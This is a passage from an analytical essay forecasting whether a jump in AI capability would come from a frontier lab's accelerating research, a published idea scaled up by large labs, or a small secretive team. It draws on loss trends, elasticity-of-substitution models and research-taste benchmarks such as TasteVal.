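Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is where the sevenfold speed-up comes from. Measured in the same way as AI Impacts' discontinuities, the nine months to November put OpenAI ahead of its old trend by:

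(0.156 × 0.75) / 0.022 − 0.75 ≈ 4.6 years

This is less than half of what AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, and several models contributed to it. But the fit leaves out an internal model, which Mowshowitz describes as a further step beyond GPT-6.2 Astra.

The size of the speed-up is uncertain. The test dataset was small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, and reports that two broad capability indexes show no matching break. Three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem, so benchmark scores can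 rise while pretraining loss hardly moves, and vice versa.

Both measures can therefore miss a jump. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while reasoning models were transforming what AI could do. Loss may also become less informative if labs agree to limit it. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that such a limit would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

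The record also does not show how much of the speed-up came from new ideas. Raschka wants the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which would help separate better methods from bigger runs. gw points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That supports gw's explanation that OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research.

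AI may also have contributed. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the rise may be more reliable than the exact share.

Outsiders can do little to check such claims. METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI held models far more powerful than their public ones. Outsiders might therefore hear about a jump on this route only months after it happened.

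The warning could be even shorter if AI first improves at a narrow set of skills. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where AI gets much better at improving algorithms but not at other valuable work. A lab's research could then speed up well before customers noticed.

The history of reasoning models gives a rough idea of how large the lead might be. DeepSeek matched o1's mathematics score about four months after OpenAI released it. nostalgebraist suspects that OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025 both came from the same kind of reinforcement learning. If so, the method took about a year to have its full effect at a close competitor. A six-month lead also matters more when progress is fast. At three times the old rate, a lab makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in 18.

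A forecast based on compute can get the number of chips right and still be wrong about the timing. Extrapolating OpenAI's pretraining loss from 2022 to 2025 would have badly underestimated how far it fell in 2026. Public models are also a poor guide to the frontier if the strongest ones stay inside the labs.

### A published idea that large labs scale up

When a small team publishes its idea, the warning period begins with the paper. gw cites outside estimates that a frontier lab's largest training runs take three to four months. The lab would also need time for smaller tests beforehand, so half a year from publication to a finished system would be quick. In the past it took longer. The first papers on step-by-step reasoning appeared two years before o1, and the Transformer paper appeared three years before GPT-3.

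But few outsiders would recognise the warning. Labs that can test promising papers at several model sizes might have months of warning, while everyone else might have very little.

All the labs can read the same paper, so the first to use it should have a fairly short lead. But a scale-dependent idea also widens the gap between labs with different amounts of compute. Suppose one lab has three times as much compute as another, and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers on the same day. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the advantage of the larger lab, in terms of the compute an LSTM would need, grows from 3 to:

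3^(0.093 / 0.067) ≈ 4.6

The paper would therefore help the richer lab more, although neither had an advantage in ideas.

A compute-based forecast should do fairly well after a new idea is published, since the size of each lab's cluster largely determines who can use the idea and how soon. Before publication, the forecast can't predict when the idea will appear. It will also underestimate the gain if it assumes that better algorithms multiply everyone's compute by the same factor.

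### A small team that goes all the way

If a small team develops a method that needs little compute in private, outsiders may get no warning. They would get some warning if the team published toy models first, as Byrnes expects.

A small team's lead would depend mainly on secrecy, because a large lab could quickly copy a method that needs little compute. The two-week run on ten H100s that Byrnes has in mind would take about 20 minutes on 10,000 H100s at full speed. Byrnes's upper estimate for the further research is 30 person-years, which 300 people at a large lab could finish in about five weeks if the work divided evenly, though research rarely does. A small team would probably lose its lead if it announced its first success, but it might hold that lead until the end by keeping quiet.

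If a small team caused the jump with a new method, a compute-based forecast would be wrong about both the date and the developer. The necessary chips would have been affordable for years, so growth in computing power would not indicate when the jump was coming. A forecaster could still give this scenario a low probability, since AI Impacts found that large discontinuities are rare, and no small team has yet turned a new method into the most capable general AI on its own.

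### Whether research labour can replace experiments

Takeoff models disagree most about what happens when AI supplies a lot of research labour but the number of chips stays the same. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With labour L and compute C both starting at 1 and equally important, a standard formula gives research output as:

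(½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The table shows what happens to output when labour grows and compute doesn't.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

If σ is below 1, even unlimited labour can't raise output past a ceiling because researchers end up waiting for experiments, whereas if σ is above 1, they can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder.

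*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, for frontier AI research. Its two models produce opposite results. In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes. In the alternative, which accounts for the growing amount of compute that frontier-scale experiments need, σ is close to 0. A lab whose compute quadruples can run no more full-sized experiments than before if its largest training run has also quadrupled in size. Whitfill and Wu caution that data on research compute and wages are limited.

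The work published in 2026 doesn't resolve the disagreement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: AI does more research per unit of compute, and fewer tasks remain that only people can do. It treats the tasks as complements, so those that still need people can limit overall progress. It deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it covers only the replacement of human labour by AI. Cunningham and colleagues include experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, and their threshold of 15% per point would be harder to reach if that bottleneck became severe.

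The disagreement depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the most valuable ideas may be hard to judge in small models, which favours a low σ. But researchers can predict the results of some large runs from small ones, as Khatri and colleagues did with reinforcement learning. A low σ would slow a self-sustaining jump inside a lab and make it hard for a small team to catch up by using hired AI researchers. It would matter much less for Byrnes's method, which by assumption needs no large experiments.

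### What AI researchers offer small teams

AI could also reduce the number of experiments that researchers need. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures experimental research taste, meaning how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. On each of eight open-ended problems in AI research, the model designed experiments and a separate coding agent ran them on one H100, with up to 40 hours of computing per attempt. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the baseline.

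Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

For a small team, the price may matter more than the speed. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including salary. A university group with $10,000 could pay for about 35 attempts by the model but only one by a person. The group could also get advice from the model on subjects none of its members had studied, which would lighten what Jones calls the burden of knowledge.

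If a public model doubles everyone's efficiency, a lab with 1,000 times as much compute as a small team keeps that 1,000-fold advantage. The gap widens if the lab uses a better model internally. If efficiency doubles every three months, a model six months ahead of the public one would be four times as efficient. Small teams gain most when labs release their best models quickly and when a problem needs little enough compute that the added efficiency brings it within their reach.

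TasteVal's results may make AI seem closer to a jump than it is. The models' final results, regardless of the compute used, doubled only every 14.6 months, much more slowly than their efficiency, and showed no sign of accelerating. Reaching a known standard faster is useful, but a jump requires going well beyond it. Real research also seldom has a clear score, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

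The models also didn't invent anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 submissions by originality, and none had a major component that was absent from the existing literature. Neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. However, the human experts didn't invent anything under these conditions either, and only 8% of their submissions substantially changed an existing component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to show originality.

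Choosing which problem to work on is a separate skill, and models seem weaker at it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models' research proposals with what scientists published the following year. The proposals matched the broad directions of that work but matched its specific approaches far less well. Matching human choices is an imperfect test because a truly surprising idea would also score badly.

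These results can substantially change forecasts. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a takeoff model in which research taste is an important input. The probability that improvements in taste alone would sustain an acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as quickly in frontier research as in problems that fit on one chip.

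### Team size when AI does the work

AI may also change how many people a research team needs. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models a laboratory in which a leader provides judgement and other members carry out the work. AI makes this work cheaper, so the leader takes on more of it and at first hires more people. Eventually AI does so many of the tasks that the team shrinks.

In Fourie's main example, having AI do a task costs a tenth as much as having a person do it. If AI can eventually do every task except the leader's, the number of members peaks when AI does about 93% of those tasks. A leader who starts with four members would have about 9 when AI does half the tasks, 26 at the peak, 10 when it does 99%, and none when it does all of them.

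Fourie's median date for the peak is early 2027 if everyone adopts AI immediately and mid-2028 with realistic delays. If a fifth or less of the tasks that AI could do remain permanently with people, the peak happens in only half of the simulations. Data up to 2025 show no effect yet, but Fourie notes that researchers began using coding agents widely only at the end of that year. Fourie expects seven fields to peak first, including algebra and theoretical computer science but not AI research.

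Even if Fourie is right, a falling headcount would not make small teams equal to large labs. The model omits experimental compute and assumes that everyone pays the same price for AI. A lone researcher could replace 26 colleagues with AI and still be unable to test an idea that needs 1,000 H100s.

### Groups of AI agents

A lab can also organise AI agents into research teams. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) argues that breakthroughs are more likely to come from varied groups of AI agents than from one superintelligent model. Agents that approach a problem differently get stuck in different places, so one can continue where another has stopped. A varied group also gives unpopular ideas more time. For example, a 1954 study convinced most doctors that bacteria didn't cause stomach ulcers, but a few researchers kept working on the bacterial theory and eventually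 proved it right. Some agents can also take risks while others check the results carefully.

Singer and Garzino Demo claim that none of this depends on specifically human features. Their evidence is mostly mathematical models and the history of human science, so it supports the general argument better than it supports any prediction about current AI systems. The argument also requires real variety. A thousand copies of one model may all miss the same solution, even with different instructions. A small team can rent models from several companies, while a large lab can train specialised versions of its own. It is unclear which produces more variety.

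Findings about human teams depend on causes that may not apply to AI. Wu and colleagues' small-team result might reflect career risks, compromises within large groups or funders' demands. AI agents have no careers to protect, and a lab can copy them, erase their memories or prevent them from communicating. It could divide 3,000 agents into 1,000 independent groups of three and fund risky projects as well as safe ones. If small groups are more original because they are independent, large labs could reproduce that advantage cheaply.

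Some problems of human teams may remain, however. The lab's managers still decide which questions the agents work on and which results get time on the large cluster. Agents that share the same training could also converge on one approach faster than people do. Nobody has yet repeated the disruption studies with teams of AI agents, so the results from human teams should change a forecast only a little in either direction.

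### Observations that would change a forecast

Evidence that a lab's research advances are speeding up its further research would suggest that a jump is more likely to come from a frontier lab. The clearest sign would be pretraining loss that kept falling quickly while training compute stayed constant, because a backlog of old ideas could explain that only for a while. Other signs would be a rise in the gain in research productivity per capability point from 9% towards 15%, AI agents beginning to produce inventions in tests like TasteVal, and a growing gap between internal and public models.

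A published idea becomes the more likely source of a jump if independent researchers find that a small team's method saves more compute as models grow, or if several labs speed up within a few months of the same paper. If one lab speeds up a year before the others, as OpenAI did with reasoning models, a private method is the better explanation. Better estimates of σ would also help, since a value close to 0 would make it more likely that a small team needs a large lab's chips before its idea can produce a jump.

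The strongest evidence that a small team could cause a jump alone would be a cheap system, trained without a large lab's model, that did well on many unrelated tests and kept improving without much more compute. The tiny puzzle-solving models have so far not shown this generality. Byrnes's claim that language models lack something essential would also become more plausible if they stopped improving despite larger clusters.

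Hearing nothing is only weak evidence against this last route. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 20% chance of producing the next jump, and thinks that four in five such projects would show no sign in the preceding year. A year without any sign should then lower the estimate only to about 17%:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 0.17
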